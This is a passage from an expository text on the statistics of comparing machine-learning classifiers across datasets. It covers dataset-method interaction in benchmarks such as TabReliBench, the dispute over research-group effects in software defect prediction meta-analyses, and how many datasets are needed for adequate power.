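*Are Random Forests Truly the Best Classifiers?* (Wainberg, Alipanahi and Frey, 2016) disputed the conclusion that random forests were "clearly the best family". Its first objection was to the original study's tuning. For most datasets, the study chose each method's settings by their accuracy on half of the rows, then tested them by cross-validation on all the rows. Half of the test rows had therefore already been used to choose the settings, which probably inflated the scores of at least some tunable methods.

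The second objection is about missing cells. Classifiers failed to run in 2.1% of cases, and the original study left those cases out of each classifier's average. As with the random networks in the previous section, the averages then cover different datasets, and shared difficulty no longer cancels. Wainberg and colleagues recomputed the averages of eight leading classifiers on the datasets that all eight had completed:

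| Method | Original mean accuracy | Corrected mean accuracy | Failed datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel extreme learning machine | 81.96% | 81.84% | 7 |
| Random forest, tuned | 82.30% | 81.78% | 1 |
| Random forest, standard setting | 81.93% | 81.58% | 1 |
| Random forest, parallel version | 81.96% | 81.32% | 0 |
| Support vector machine, best version | 81.81% | 81.30% | 2 |

Three more support vector machines follow, with corrected averages between 80.82% and 81.17%. The correction changes no average by more than 0.7 points, but it puts the neural network first. The parallel random forest's average drops the most, although that method had never failed.

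The original study also had to fill in missing cells for its significance tests, and according to Wainberg and colleagues it used 82%, the random forest's overall average. This brings the dataset effect back into the comparison. On a dataset where most methods score 30%, a classifier that crashed would appear to beat them by 52 points, and a classifier that failed on every dataset would count as equal to the random forest. But removing the failed cases and using a rank-based test didn't change which differences were significant. In both versions of the tests, the random forest isn't significantly different from the best support vector machine or from the kernel network.

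The most informative figures in the reply are two sums. Across the 119 datasets on which both methods ran, the random forest's leads over the support vector machine add up to 220.4 points, and the support vector machine's leads add up to 219.6. The average gap is therefore

$$\frac{220.4 - 219.6}{119} \approx 0.007 \text{ points}$$

while the average size of the gap, ignoring its direction, is

$$\frac{220.4 + 219.6}{119} \approx 3.7 \text{ points}$$

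Almost all of the difference between these two methods is therefore interaction between method and dataset, and some of that is luck in the splits. Choosing between them would help only if the choice were made separately for each dataset. Fernández-Delgado and colleagues had argued that the random forest's leads added up to more than its deficits (193.8 points against 139.8). Those sums are for the tuned random forest in the table, whose average lead of just under half a point isn't significant either.

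Counting how many of the top classifiers belong to one family is another problem, because near-copies of a good method fill the top of a ranking without adding evidence that the method is good. The original study reported that three of the five best classifiers were random forests, but all three run the same program with different wrappers and settings.

### Boosted trees, neural networks and 3,030 datasets

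More recent comparisons have mostly been about whether gradient-boosted trees or neural networks do better on tabular data. *OmniTabBench* (Jiang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) cites three studies in which boosted trees did better on average and four in which neural networks did. The studies used different collections of datasets, one with only five and another with 11. McElfresh and colleagues (2023) compared many methods on a larger set of classification datasets and chose the 36 they judged hardest for their benchmark, TabZilla.

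Jiang and colleagues gathered 8,558 datasets from OpenML, UCI and the competition site Kaggle. They used a language model and a set of rules to remove duplicates and unsuitable tasks, leaving 3,847. They then ran four methods on each dataset and kept the 3,030 on which at least one method scored between 0.1 and 0.9. For classification the score was F1, which combines precision and recall; for regression it was R², the share of variation the predictions explain. Wine would probably be removed at this step because it is too easy. The filter removes datasets at both ends of the scale, so dataset effects are smaller among the remaining datasets than in the original pool.

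They ran eight methods with default settings: three kinds of boosted trees, four neural networks and TabPFN, a tabular foundation model. TabPFN could handle 1,815 of the datasets. On those, they took the best score within each family and counted which family won:

| Family | Methods | Share of wins | Share if all eight methods were interchangeable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boosted trees | 3 | 31.6% | 37.5% |
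| Neural networks | 4 | 33.9% | 50.0% |
| TabPFN | 1 | 34.5% | 12.5% |

Jiang and colleagues conclude from the near-tie that there is no dominant winner, which is right in the sense that no family wins on most datasets. But on each dataset, the count uses the best test score from three boosted-tree methods and from four neural networks. TabPFN is a single method and still won slightly more often than either family, at almost three times its share in the last column. That share is only a rough baseline, because near-identical methods within a family would tend to win on the same datasets. TabPFN also had the best average rank of the eight methods, so the same scores support both "no dominant winner" and "one method is best on average".

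Win counts also don't show how large each win was, and each score came from a single split that held out 20% of the rows for testing. The smallest datasets had 100 rows, so some wins were decided on just 20 test rows. In random samples of fewer than 50 datasets, a neural network or a boosted-tree method sometimes ranked first, ahead of TabPFN.

### TabReliBench

Zhao and colleagues published the most detailed decomposition of a large score table in October 2026. They started with the 51 datasets in the TabArena benchmark, but judged these too few to study how scores depend on the dataset, so they added datasets from OpenML until they had 160 for classification and 81 for regression. Each added dataset had to have at least 200 rows, which excludes Wine, and at most 500 columns. Classification datasets could have at most ten classes.

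Each of five splits used a sample of up to 10,000 rows, half for training and half for testing. The main analysis covers 11 tabular foundation models on classification and nine on regression. The models come from six development lines and include four successive versions of TabPFN.

For accuracy, the interaction share among the 11 models was 2.28%. Dataset and method effects made up the other 97.72%, nearly all of it from datasets. The models' median accuracies range only from 89.0% to 90.5%, whereas the latest TabPFN alone scores below 78.5% on a quarter of the datasets and above 97.0% on another quarter.

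Because shares are based on squares, a share of 2.28% means that the standard deviation of the interactions is the square root of 0.0228, or about 15%, of the standard deviation of all the scores. If the scores have a standard deviation of 14 points, as those quartiles roughly suggest, the typical interaction is about two points, which is more than the whole range of the models' medians. The foundation models therefore resemble the four random networks in the previous section, in that they score low on the same datasets but their order changes from one dataset to the next.

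Some of that interaction could be luck. To separate the two, Zhao and colleagues went back to the individual splits and wrote the score of method $m$ on split $s$ of dataset $d$ as

$$Y_{dms} = \mu + a_d + b_m + c_{dm} + e_{ds} + \varepsilon_{dms}$$

Here $e_{ds}$ measures how easy a split was for all methods together, and $\varepsilon_{dms}$ is what remains, such as one method's good fortune on one split. The changes in the gaps between methods among the five splits of a dataset give an estimate of the variance of $\varepsilon$, which is the single-split luck in the previous section's formula. With that estimate, Zhao and colleagues could subtract the luck from the interaction. The correction matters far more for some measures than for others:

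| Measure | Interaction share | After removing split noise |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 2.28% | 2.13% |
| Brier score (squared error of the predicted probabilities) | 1.63% | 1.60% |
| Gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy | 11.29% | 8.78% |
| R² (regression) | 4.50% | 3.81% |
| Coverage error (regression) | 27.82% | 19.90% |
| Coverage error in the worst-covered subgroup (regression) | 25.96% | 4.90% |

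By this estimate, about 93% of the interaction in accuracy was repeatable. With one split instead of five, the figure would have been about 73%, and the rest would have been noise. The correction is needed because the last two rows of the table have almost equal uncorrected shares, but most of the first is repeatable and most of the second is noise. These estimates apply to repeated splits of the same data, and freshly collected data could vary more.

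### A small but consistent method effect

Zhao and colleagues then added five more conventional entries. One was BART, which adds up many small trees using Bayesian statistics. The other four were RealMLP, a neural network trained from scratch on each dataset, and XGBoost, a popular version of gradient-boosted trees, each entered with both fixed and tuned settings.

On classification, datasets still accounted for most of the variation in accuracy, but all 11 foundation models had a better mean rank for accuracy than all five conventional entries. The worst-ranked foundation model, an early version of TabDPT, had a mean rank of 9.38 out of 16, while the best-ranked conventional entry, BART, had 11.30.

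The mean ranks also show how often the foundation models beat the conventional entries. A method's rank on a dataset is one plus the number of methods ahead of it. The five conventional entries have mean ranks of 11.30, 11.32, 13.22, 13.70 and 13.88, which add up to 63.42. If they competed only with each other, their ranks would add up to 1 + 2 + 3 + 4 + 5 = 15. The remaining 48.42 is the average number of pairings per dataset in which a foundation model finished ahead of a conventional entry. Each dataset has 11 × 5 = 55 pairings of a foundation model with a conventional entry, so the foundation models won 88% of them, counting a tie as half a win. The same calculation for R² on the regression datasets gives 94%.

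A method effect can be this consistent and still have a tiny share. In invented table A, one method led by two points on every dataset, but the method share was 0.4%.

Summaries that don't compare methods on the same dataset can hide such an effect. RealMLP with fixed settings had the worst mean rank for accuracy of the 16 entries (13.88), but its median accuracy of 89.3% was slightly above the 89.0% of the first TabICL, a foundation model with a mean rank of 9.04. The two medians can come from different datasets, because each is the middle of that method's scores. Ranking the methods within each dataset before averaging removes the difficulty they share.

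Zhao and colleagues attribute the larger method and interaction shares on regression to the greater variety of methods, and that must be part of the explanation. But XGBoost also did unusually badly. Its median R² was 0.57 with fixed settings and 0.74 with tuning, while BART reached 0.85 and the foundation models 0.86 to 0.90. XGBoost was trained to predict 199 quantiles of the target, which were averaged to get a single prediction, and it was limited to 256 rounds of tree building. It might have done better if trained to predict the target directly, so part of the larger method effect on regression probably comes from this setup.

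The design favours foundation models in other ways too. The limits on columns and classes keep the added datasets within the range intended for an early TabPFN, and no method trained on more than 5,000 rows. RealMLP and XGBoost had to set aside a fifth of their training rows to decide when to stop training and, in the tuned versions, to choose settings. They didn't retrain on all the rows afterwards, while the foundation models used every row. These differences may explain some of the lead, although BART also used every row and still ranked behind all 11.

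### Predicting the winner from a dataset's properties

If the interaction is real, researchers might be able to predict which method will do best on a new dataset from its meta-features, which are properties such as size, class balance or number of categorical features. Zhao and colleagues computed 62 meta-features for each classification dataset, using only training rows. Some describe the features alone, some the classes alone, and some the relation between the two. The rest come from quick trial runs of simple models, such as logistic regression and small trees.

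They set two separate prediction tasks. Let $\hat B_m$ be the average score of method $m$ on the datasets available for learning. For a dataset held back from learning,

$$q_d = \frac{1}{M}\sum_m (A_{dm} - \hat B_m), \qquad h_{dm} = A_{dm} - \hat B_m - q_d$$

The first quantity, $q_d$, is how far the methods' average score on dataset $d$ is above or below its usual level. The second, $h_{dm}$, is how far method $m$'s score on that dataset is above or below its usual score plus $q_d$. Suppose three methods usually score 80, 82 and 84, but score 70, 71 and 78 on a new dataset. Their scores drop by 10, 11 and 6 points, an average of 9, so $q_d$ is −9 and the three values of $h_{dm}$ are −1, −2 and +3. A user who can predict $q_d$ knows how hard the dataset will be, but also needs $h_{dm}$ to choose a method.

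Zhao and colleagues used ridge regression, a form of linear regression that keeps its coefficients small, and checked the results with an ensemble of randomized trees. In each round, they trained on four fifths of the datasets and predicted the rest. Meta-features predicted the group shift in accuracy well enough to be useful. The meta-features that relate features to classes improved the predictions most, and the trial runs added little. For the differences between methods, the predictions were hardly better than assuming that each method keeps its usual lead or deficit. This was also true with the randomized trees and when the five conventional entries were included.

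The strongest single sign of difficulty was how often a row's five nearest neighbours belonged to another class, which had a rank correlation of −0.78 with the median accuracy of the 16 methods. Yeast fits this pattern, since nearest-neighbour classification gets about half its rows wrong. The number of training rows was only weakly related to accuracy. These correlations across the 160 datasets don't show that overlap between classes causes the errors, though it almost certainly contributes.

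A researcher could easily mistake a prediction of how hard a dataset is for a prediction of which method will do best on it. Zhao and colleagues trained a separate predictor for each method, and the predictors explained between 41% and 69% of the variation in classification scores on held-out datasets. But a predictor can reach those figures just by detecting which datasets are hard. If 16 predictors all do this, their forecasts will rise and fall together and may not help a researcher pick the best method for a new dataset.

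Split noise can't explain the failure to predict the differences in accuracy, because about 93% of the interaction among foundation models was repeatable. The results don't settle whether the 62 meta-features miss the properties that matter or 160 datasets are too few to learn how those properties combine. According to Zhao and colleagues, Herre and colleagues (2026) tried to predict the gaps between families of methods, or between selected pairs, on the smaller TabArena collection, and also found limited predictability on held-out datasets.

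Jiang and colleagues are more optimistic. McElfresh and colleagues had related the gap between neural networks and boosted trees to a weighted combination of several meta-features. Jiang and colleagues looked at meta-features one at a time, comparing the averages for the datasets that each family won:

| Winning family | Rows | Rows per column | Categorical features | Skewness of features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
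| Boosted trees | 6,144 | 350 | 44% | 0.80 |
| Neural networks | 8,260 | 399 | 57% | 0.65 |
| TabPFN | 2,773 | 166 | 37% | 0.63 |

The differences in row count and in the share of categorical features are statistically significant for every pair of families, and they are plausible because TabPFN's designers built it for small tables. But these are differences between averages over hundreds of datasets, and with samples that large, even groups that overlap heavily can have significantly different averages. The table doesn't show how often a rule such as "use TabPFN below 3,000 rows" would pick the best method for a new dataset. Zhao and colleagues ran that harder test, but mostly on methods that are more alike than trees and neural networks are.

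Jiang and colleagues' explanation for the last column is doubtful. They suggest that boosted trees win on skewed features because trees use only the order of the values, which skewness doesn't affect. But before running any method, they clipped the extreme values of the numeric features and applied a quantile transform, which evens out the distribution of values. Neural networks and TabPFN therefore received features with most of the skewness removed. If skewed datasets do favour boosted trees in this experiment, the reason is more likely some other property that tends to accompany skewness.

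The best-ranked method can vary with a meta-feature as simple as the number of classes. When Fernández-Delgado and colleagues repeated their analysis on only the 55 datasets with two classes, a committee of small neural networks rose from tenth to first by mean rank, and the parallel random forest fell from first to fifth. The committee's average accuracy on those datasets was 83.0%, compared with 82.6% for the random forest.

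## Meta-analyses of published classifier comparisons

A meta-analysis pools the results of many published studies. It can cover more methods and datasets than one team could test, but most pairings of method and dataset have no published score, unlike in a complete experiment. Each research team also chose its own methods and datasets, so a method's scores may come mostly from easy datasets, or from researchers who know that method especially well. Dataset, method and research team then vary together, and an analysis of variance cannot assign each a definite share of the variation in scores.

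### Comparing methods that never met

Jamain and Hand (2008), in *Mining Supervised Classification Performance Studies*, collected 5,807 published classification results and tried to assess the methods overall. One of their tools was the Bradley-Terry model, which works from wins and losses instead of scores. (A Bayesian version for comparing methods across datasets came later, from Wainer (2022), in *A Bayesian Bradley-Terry model to compare multiple ML algorithms*.) The model gives each method $i$ a positive strength $s_i$ and assumes that

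$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{s_i}{s_i + s_j}$$

Each win or loss compares two methods on the same dataset, so difficulty that affects both equally cancels out. The model can also compare two methods that were never run on the same dataset, if both were compared with a third. Suppose method A beat B on two thirds of the datasets they shared, and B beat C on two thirds of theirs. Strengths of 4, 2 and 1 fit both records, so the model predicts that A would beat C on 80% of datasets, even if no study ran both. This assumes that A's lead over B would carry over to the datasets on which B was compared with C, which may not hold if the interaction between method and dataset is large.

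Jamain and Hand concluded that the literature "hardly allows large-scale investigations". The data for their companion study, *Where are the large and difficult datasets?* (2009), help explain why. They sorted the methods into 64 types, but the median dataset had results for only 11. Classification trees accounted for more than a third of the results. Some articles identified a dataset only by its name or an acronym.

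Studies that name the same classifier and dataset may still describe different experiments. Hand (2006), in *Classifier Technology and the Illusion of Progress*, points out that one "neural network" may have a single hidden node and another many, and that one author may drop incomplete rows while another fills in the missing values. Researchers also tend to get the best results from the methods they know best, which favours new methods tested by their inventors.

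Hand used the same database to check how much sophisticated methods gain over linear discriminant analysis, a 1936 method that separates classes with flat boundaries. The table below gives three of the ten randomly chosen datasets, and all ten show the same pattern.

| Dataset | Error of majority baseline | Error of linear method | Lowest published error | Share of possible improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
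| Pima (diabetes) | 35.0% | 22.1% | 19.8% | 85% |
| Vehicle | 75.0% | 21.6% | 14.5% | 88% |
| Breast Wisconsin | 34.5% | 3.8% | 2.6% | 96% |

The last column is the linear method's improvement over the majority baseline, divided by the improvement of the best published result. This ratio is at least 85% on all ten datasets, but it depends heavily on the baseline. The linear method trails the best result by 7.1 points on Vehicle and only 2.3 on Pima, yet the ratio is higher on Vehicle because the baseline there is so poor. These figures support Hand's claim that simple methods achieve most of the possible improvement, but a seven-point gap can still matter to a user.

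### Why larger datasets had lower error rates

The 2009 study covers 5,203 error rates from 45 articles and 146 datasets, 101 of them from UCI. Jamain and Hand noticed that error rates were lower on larger datasets. They fitted a line to the logit of the error rate, $\log(e/(1-e))$, against the logarithm of the number of rows, and found a slope of −0.30. A dataset with ten times as many rows therefore had about half the odds of an error, which corresponds to an error rate of about 11% instead of 20%.

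More training data usually improves a classifier, but this trend runs across different datasets, which could have been hard or easy regardless of size. Jamain and Hand tried several explanations:

- The majority baseline hardly changed with size (a slope of −0.03), so the larger datasets weren't easier in that respect.
- Allowing for the number of features left the slope at −0.31.
- Studies using cross-validation and studies using a single test set gave similar slopes, −0.31 and −0.27.
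- Removing the largest 5% of sizes gave −0.32.

They also simulated a simple two-class problem. As the training set grew from 50 to 10,000 rows, the logit of the error fell by only 0.14, compared with 1.58 for the trend in the literature. This suggests that learning from more data explains little of the trend. But the simulated problem suited the linear method perfectly, so there was little to learn from extra rows. Harder problems could have steeper learning curves.

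Jamain and Hand suspect that people who build datasets start with a few examples and, if the results look unpromising, add variables, change the problem or give up. Datasets that are both large and difficult would therefore rarely reach a repository. They offer this explanation for lack of a better one, and had no records of abandoned datasets to test it.

The trend is weak, with size explaining 12% of the variation in the logit of the error. Wine and Yeast go against it, since Yeast has eight times as many rows as Wine and is far harder. The regression also treats results on the same dataset as independent, although each dataset has about 36 results on average and these share its difficulty. The slope is therefore more uncertain than the published standard error of 0.01 implies. Whatever its cause, the trend concerns dataset effects and doesn't show whether the gaps between methods change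 with size.

### 600 results on software defects

Software defect prediction is the attempt to identify the parts of a program that contain faults. In *Researcher Bias*, Shepperd, Bowes and Hall (2014) investigated why published results in this field vary so much. They started from a review of 208 studies published between 2000 and 2010, applied quality criteria, and ended with 42 studies and 600 results.

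The studies reported different performance measures, so Shepperd and colleagues reconstructed the counts of correct and incorrect predictions and converted every result to the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC):

$$\text{MCC} = \frac{TP \cdot TN - FP \cdot FN}{\sqrt{(TP+FP)(TP+FN)(TN+FP)(TN+FN)}}$$

$TP$ and $FN$ are the faulty parts that the classifier catches and misses. $TN$ and $FP$ are the sound parts that it clears and wrongly flags. Suppose 20 of 100 parts are faulty, and a classifier catches ten of them and wrongly flags ten sound parts. Its accuracy is 80%, the same as always predicting "sound", but its MCC is (700 − 100)/1,600 = 0.375. Across the 600 results, MCC ranged from −0.50 to 0.99, with a median of 0.31.

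Shepperd and colleagues sorted the results by classifier, dataset, input metrics and research group. They grouped classifiers into seven families plus a benchmark category, and 87 datasets into 24 families. The input metrics, or features, could describe the code itself, its changes between versions or how people developed it. Linking coauthors produced 23 research groups.

They used a random-effects analysis of variance, which treats the groups or datasets as samples from a larger population and estimates how much each factor contributes to the variation. They analysed each factor alone, then built a joint model by adding factors in order of size, so that each factor is credited only with variation that earlier factors haven't explained.

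| Factor | Share when alone | Share in the joint model |
|---|---|---|
| Research group | 31.0% | 31.0% |
| Dataset family | 31.0% | 11.2% |
| Input metrics | 12.4% | 5.2% |
| Classifier family | 8.2% | 1.3% |
| Group × classifier | | 6.6% |
| Group × dataset | | 1.0% |
| Unexplained | | 43.6% |

Shepperd and colleagues concluded that "it matters more who does the work than what is done." They suggested that groups differ in expertise and may be biased towards particular results. They recommended blind analysis, in which researchers examine results without knowing which method produced them. The group × classifier interaction fits the expertise explanation, since it measures how much better a classifier family performs when some groups use it than when others do.

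Shepperd and colleagues found no significant interaction between classifier and dataset, and took this as evidence against the idea that different classifiers suit different datasets. The evidence is weak because more than half of the results used NASA data, and the model treats all the NASA datasets as one family. If one classifier did better on some NASA datasets and worse on others, the model would leave that variation unexplained. Complete experiments, which keep datasets separate, do find such interactions.

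The table is also extremely sparse, since 600 results can fill at most 2% of the 23 × 24 × 7 × 8 = 30,912 possible combinations of the four factors. Because the groups overlap so little, the group × dataset interaction has only two degrees of freedom, and we can learn almost nothing from its 1.0% share about how groups' results vary across datasets.

### Why entangled factors have no unique shares

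Suppose research group A scores 90 on an easy dataset and 80 on a hard one, while group B scores 80 and 70. The group and the dataset matter equally here, because changing either one changes the score by ten points.

Now suppose each group publishes four results. If A publishes three on the easy dataset and one on the hard one, and B does the reverse, the overall average is 80 and the total sum of squares is 600. Group A averages 87.5 and B averages 72.5, so if the group is entered first, its sum of squares is 8 × 7.5² = 450, or 75% of the total, which leaves 25% for the dataset. But the dataset averages are also 87.5 and 72.5, so if the dataset is entered first, it accounts for 75% and the group for 25%.

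| Group A's results (easy, hard) | Group B's results (easy, hard) | Factor entered first | Factor entered second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 2 | 2, 2 | 50% | 50% |
| 3, 1 | 1, 3 | 75% | 25% |
| 4, 0 | 0, 4 | 100% | 0% |

In the balanced design, the order makes no difference. In the middle row, half of the variation could be attributed to either factor, and the scores don't determine which. The ten-point gap between the groups is still easy to find by comparing them on the same dataset. In the last row, that comparison is impossible because the groups have no dataset in common.

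The defect-prediction figures follow the same pattern as the middle row. Research group and dataset family each account for 31.0% alone, but only 42.2% together, because their shares overlap by 19.8 points. Whichever factor enters the model first gets 31.0%, including the overlap, and the other gets 11.2%. The research group entered first because its share alone was 31.01%, against 31.00% for the dataset family.

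### The dispute over research groups

In *Comments on "Researcher Bias"* (2016), Tantithamthavorn, McIntosh and colleagues re-analysed the 600 results and found that the factors were closely associated. Cramér's V, which runs from 0 (no association) to 1 (the strongest possible), was 0.65 between research group and input metrics, 0.56 between group and dataset, and 0.54 between group and classifier. Thirteen of the 23 groups had used only one dataset family. They also fitted the model with the factors in all 24 possible orders, on 1,000 random resamples of the data. Research group and dataset each looked more important when it came early in the order.

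Tantithamthavorn and colleagues then kept only the results on Eclipse, a large software project, to hold the dataset family constant. They fitted one model with research group and classifier, and another with input metrics and classifier. The metrics model explained more of the variation (adjusted R² of 0.36, against 0.19). They concluded that the apparent effect of the research group has more to do with groups reusing the same data and metrics than with the groups themselves.

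Shepperd, Hall and Bowes (2017), in *Authors' Reply to "Comments on 'Researcher Bias'"*, objected that the Eclipse analysis used only 126 of the 600 results and seven of the 23 groups. They repeated the analysis on the 351 NASA results, which came from 14 groups and all used the same family of metrics. In these results, the research group accounted for 21.2% of the variation and the classifier for 4.9%. They accepted that the order of the factors affects the shares, and that the research group probably stands in for things such as expertise or preferred analysis techniques.

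The NASA result is good evidence that groups obtained different scores for reasons other than their choice of metrics. It is weaker evidence that they would have differed on identical data, since they may have used different NASA datasets or prepared the same ones differently. The Eclipse result shows that metrics can matter more than the group in one part of the literature, but it is little evidence about the other 79%. Each side's argument is reasonable for the data it chose, but neither subset can establish a share for the whole field.

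### What remains of the classifier's share

The classifier's share was small in all of the original authors' analyses, but it varied several-fold:

| Data | Results | Research group | Classifier family |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, each factor alone | 600 | 31.0% | 8.2% |
| All, joint model | 600 | 31.0% | 1.3% |
| NASA only | 351 | 21.2% | 4.9% |
| Eclipse only, with metrics | 126 | 3.6% | 2.4% (not significant) |

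Tantithamthavorn and colleagues found a larger classifier effect on Eclipse. In the model that included research group, the partial effect size was 0.122 for the classifier and 0.127 for the group, so the two look about equally important here. Partial effect sizes are generally higher than the shares in the table, however.

The 1.3% figure is therefore one of several defensible estimates, and noise alone would account for about half of it. An omega-squared correction based on the published sums of squares lowers it to about 0.7%, but lowers the 31% for research group only to 29%.

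Grouping methods into broad families also hides differences between them. Random forests have no separate family in the analysis, so any advantage they have over single decision trees doesn't count towards the classifier's share. As in the complete experiments, a small share doesn't rule out one classifier consistently outperforming another on the same data. The safest conclusion is that knowing the classifier family alone helps little in predicting a published score.

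Some papers copy a competitor's score from an earlier article instead of running the competitor again. Even if both papers use the same dataset, such as Yeast, the gap between the scores includes the effect of any difference in how the two teams prepared the data, chose settings and made splits. Running both methods in one experiment removes most of these differences, although researchers may still tune their own method more carefully.

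### Giving several teams the same data

Assigning the same datasets to every team helps separate dataset effects from differences between teams, because no team can pick easier datasets. In the MAQC Consortium's *The MicroArray Quality Control (MAQC)-II study of common practices* (2010), 36 teams analysed the same six gene-expression datasets and built more than 30,000 models.

Ding (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Classical Machine Learning on Tabular Data*, gave 127 graduate students a fixed protocol and assigned each of them three of 18 datasets. Each dataset and method had results from 11 to 30 students, who used the same random seed. They trained on growing parts of the data, and Ding fitted the curve

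$$\text{error}(N) = aN^{-b} + c$$

where $N$ is the number of training rows, $c$ is the error that more data can't remove, and $b$ controls how quickly the rest shrinks. For the same dataset and method, $b$ still varied between students, with a standard deviation averaging 14% of its mean. Ding attributes this to choices that the protocol left open, such as how to encode categories and handle missing values.

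For boosted trees, the median $b$ was 0.48, which means that doubling the data removes 28% of the removable error. If $b$ is 14% lower or higher, the figure is about 25% or 32%. The difference is modest, but the students took the same course and followed the same instructions, so independent research groups would probably differ more. Because the study measures the spread in fitted curves rather than in accuracy, its result can't be compared directly with the 31% from defect prediction.

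### Later meta-analyses

Pooling defect-prediction studies hasn't become much easier. *A Meta-analytical Comparison of Naive Bayes and Random Forest* (2023) found 62 studies and reports that about 90% of the data came from two repositories, PROMISE and NASA. In *An Audit of Machine Learning Experiments on Software Defect Prediction*, Destefanis, Yousefi, Shepperd and colleagues (2026) sampled 101 papers from an estimated 1,585 published between 2019 and 2023. Each paper used between 1 and 365 datasets and between 1 and 34 methods. Almost half of the papers gave too little information for others to reproduce them easily, and all but one had at least one of the nine problems the audit looked for.

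Statistical models for pooled results have improved in other fields. *A meta-analysis on the performance of machine-learning based language models* (2025), which covers programs that detect sentiment in text, separates variation within studies from variation between them. This avoids treating several results from one paper as independent, but the between-study variation still combines the effects of the team, the data and the data preparation. In *Autoscoring Anticlimax* (2026), on the automatic marking of short answers, the most conservative model includes separate effects for the exam question, study, language model and type of training, and lets the effect of a question vary with the other three. Exam questions correspond to datasets here, so this variation is equivalent to interaction between the dataset and the other factors. Such a model represents uncertainty more accurately, but it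 can't separate the effects of two factors that always occur together.

The results of medical meta-analyses depend heavily on what researchers pool. The studies below use the AUC, the probability that a model gives a randomly chosen patient with the condition a higher risk than a randomly chosen patient without it. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of risk prediction models for anastomotic leak* (2026) reported a pooled AUC of 0.846 for two studies of machine-learning models and 0.775 for four other studies of traditional regression models. The difference wasn't significant (p = 0.09), and even a significant one could have arisen because risk was easier to predict for the patients in the two machine-learning studies.

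*The Efficacy of Electronic Health Record-Based Artificial Intelligence Models for Early Detection* (2026) reports significantly higher AUCs for neural networks than for logistic regression, random forests and boosted trees in predicting pancreatic cancer (p < 0.001). This p-value overstates the evidence because the pairwise comparisons used fixed-effects models, which don't account for variation between results beyond sampling error. The paper estimates that such variation made up 99.5% of the total.

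*Comparing machine learning models and traditional approaches* (2026), on coronary artery disease, instead calculated the gap between the machine-learning and traditional AUCs within each study, then averaged the gaps. When both models predict for the same patients, the difficulty of those patients cancels out, just as the dataset effect does in a complete score table. The pooled gap can still favour machine learning if the authors put more effort into those models than into the traditional ones.

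## How much six datasets can show statistically

A comparison of two methods can answer two questions: which method is better on a particular dataset, such as Yeast, and which will be better on a dataset nobody has tried yet. In 1998, the computer scientist Thomas Dietterich listed the questions such experiments can address and called the second one, his Question 9, "perhaps the most fundamental and difficult question in machine learning".

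In most papers that propose a new method, researchers are trying to answer Question 9. Boulesteix, Hable and colleagues (2013), in *A Statistical Framework for Hypothesis Testing in Real Data Comparison Studies*, point out that researchers do so implicitly whenever they write that their method performs better than existing ones on real datasets. For this question, each dataset provides one observation, the gap between the two methods' scores on it. A study on six datasets therefore has a sample size of six, regardless of how many rows the datasets have or splits the researchers make. Demšar (2006), in *Statistical Comparisons of Classifiers over Multiple Data Sets*, counts the sample this way and recommends tests that many later studies have adopted.

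### More splits or more datasets

Let $s$ be the standard deviation of the gaps across $D$ datasets. The difficulty that both methods share has already cancelled out of each gap, so a collection of very unequal datasets doesn't by itself make $s$ large. The standard error of the mean gap is

$$\text{SE} = \frac{s}{\sqrt{D}}$$

If the researcher drew a new collection of the same size, its mean gap would typically differ from the long-run value by roughly this amount.

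Boulesteix and colleagues divide the variance of a gap into real variation between datasets and measurement noise, much like the earlier formula for the interaction. If $\tau$ is the standard deviation of the true gaps, $\sigma$ is the noise in the gap on a single split, and each dataset has $R$ independent splits, then

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{\tau^2 + \sigma^2/R}{D}}$$

Suppose $\tau$ is 3 points and $\sigma$ is 2 points:

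| Datasets | Splits per dataset | Standard error of the mean gap |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1 | 1.47 points |
| 6 | 10 | 1.25 points |
| 6 | unlimited | 1.22 points |
| 12 | 1 | 1.04 points |
| 24 | 1 | 0.74 points |

Twelve datasets with one split each give a more precise estimate than six datasets with unlimited splits. In practice, extra splits help even less than the formula suggests, because they reuse the same rows and so aren't independent.

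With six datasets, a 95% confidence interval extends 2.57 standard errors on either side of the mean gap. If the gaps have a standard deviation of 3 points, that is 3.1 points each way. An average lead of two points would then be compatible with anything from a true deficit of about one point to a true lead of about five.

The random networks from earlier give an even wider interval. On Balance, Car and Yeast, edRVFL-FIS-C's gaps over Fuzzy BLS are +0.5, −3.2 and +2.1 points, with a mean of −0.2 and a standard deviation of 2.7. With only three datasets the multiplier rises to 4.30, so the interval runs from about −7.0 to +6.6.

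### How many datasets a one-point gap needs

The same quantities tell a researcher how many datasets to collect. Suppose the true mean gap is $\Delta$, and the researcher wants an 80% chance of a significant result at the 5% level in a two-sided test. The number of datasets needed is approximately

$$D \approx (1.96 + 0.84)^2\left(\frac{s}{\Delta}\right)^2$$

For a gap of 1 point and a standard deviation of 3 points, this gives 7.85 × 9, or about 71 datasets, plus two more to allow for $s$ being an estimate. Boulesteix and colleagues use a one-sided version, which tests only whether the new method is better and gives about 57 for the same case.

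With six datasets and the same gap, the chance of a significant result is only about 10%. The gap would have to be about 4.3 points to raise that chance to 80%.

A standard deviation of 3 points isn't too high an estimate for methods of different kinds. In the comparison of 179 classifiers, the random forest and the support vector machine were equally accurate on average but 3.7 points apart on a typical dataset, so the standard deviation of their gaps is at least 3.7 points. Showing a one-point average gap between two such methods would take at least 108 datasets.

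Closely related methods usually have steadier gaps, as Boulesteix and colleagues found in an experiment on 50 gene-expression datasets. They ran the same simple linear classifier with all the genes, the best 500, the best 20 or the best 10. Three of the six comparisons show how much the standard deviation matters:

| Comparison | Mean gap in error rate | Standard deviation of the gaps | One-sided p-value |
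|---|---|---|---|
| All genes and 500 genes | 3.8 points | 6 points | 0.00005 |
| All genes and 10 genes | 3.6 points | 10 points | 0.009 |
| 20 genes and 10 genes | 0.9 points | 2 points | 0.0002 |

A p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the observed one if the methods were equivalent. The 0.9-point gap has a lower p-value than the 3.6-point gap because it varies much less across datasets.

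They also examined three published comparisons of methods for gene-expression data, which used six, seven and 11 datasets. From the standard deviations in those comparisons, they conclude that studies with 5 to 10 datasets are "substantially underpowered". Gaps may vary more on gene-expression data than on UCI tables, because gene-expression datasets tend to have few rows and thousands of features. But the formula applies to both, and a pilot study can provide a rough value of $s$.

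### Tests for two methods

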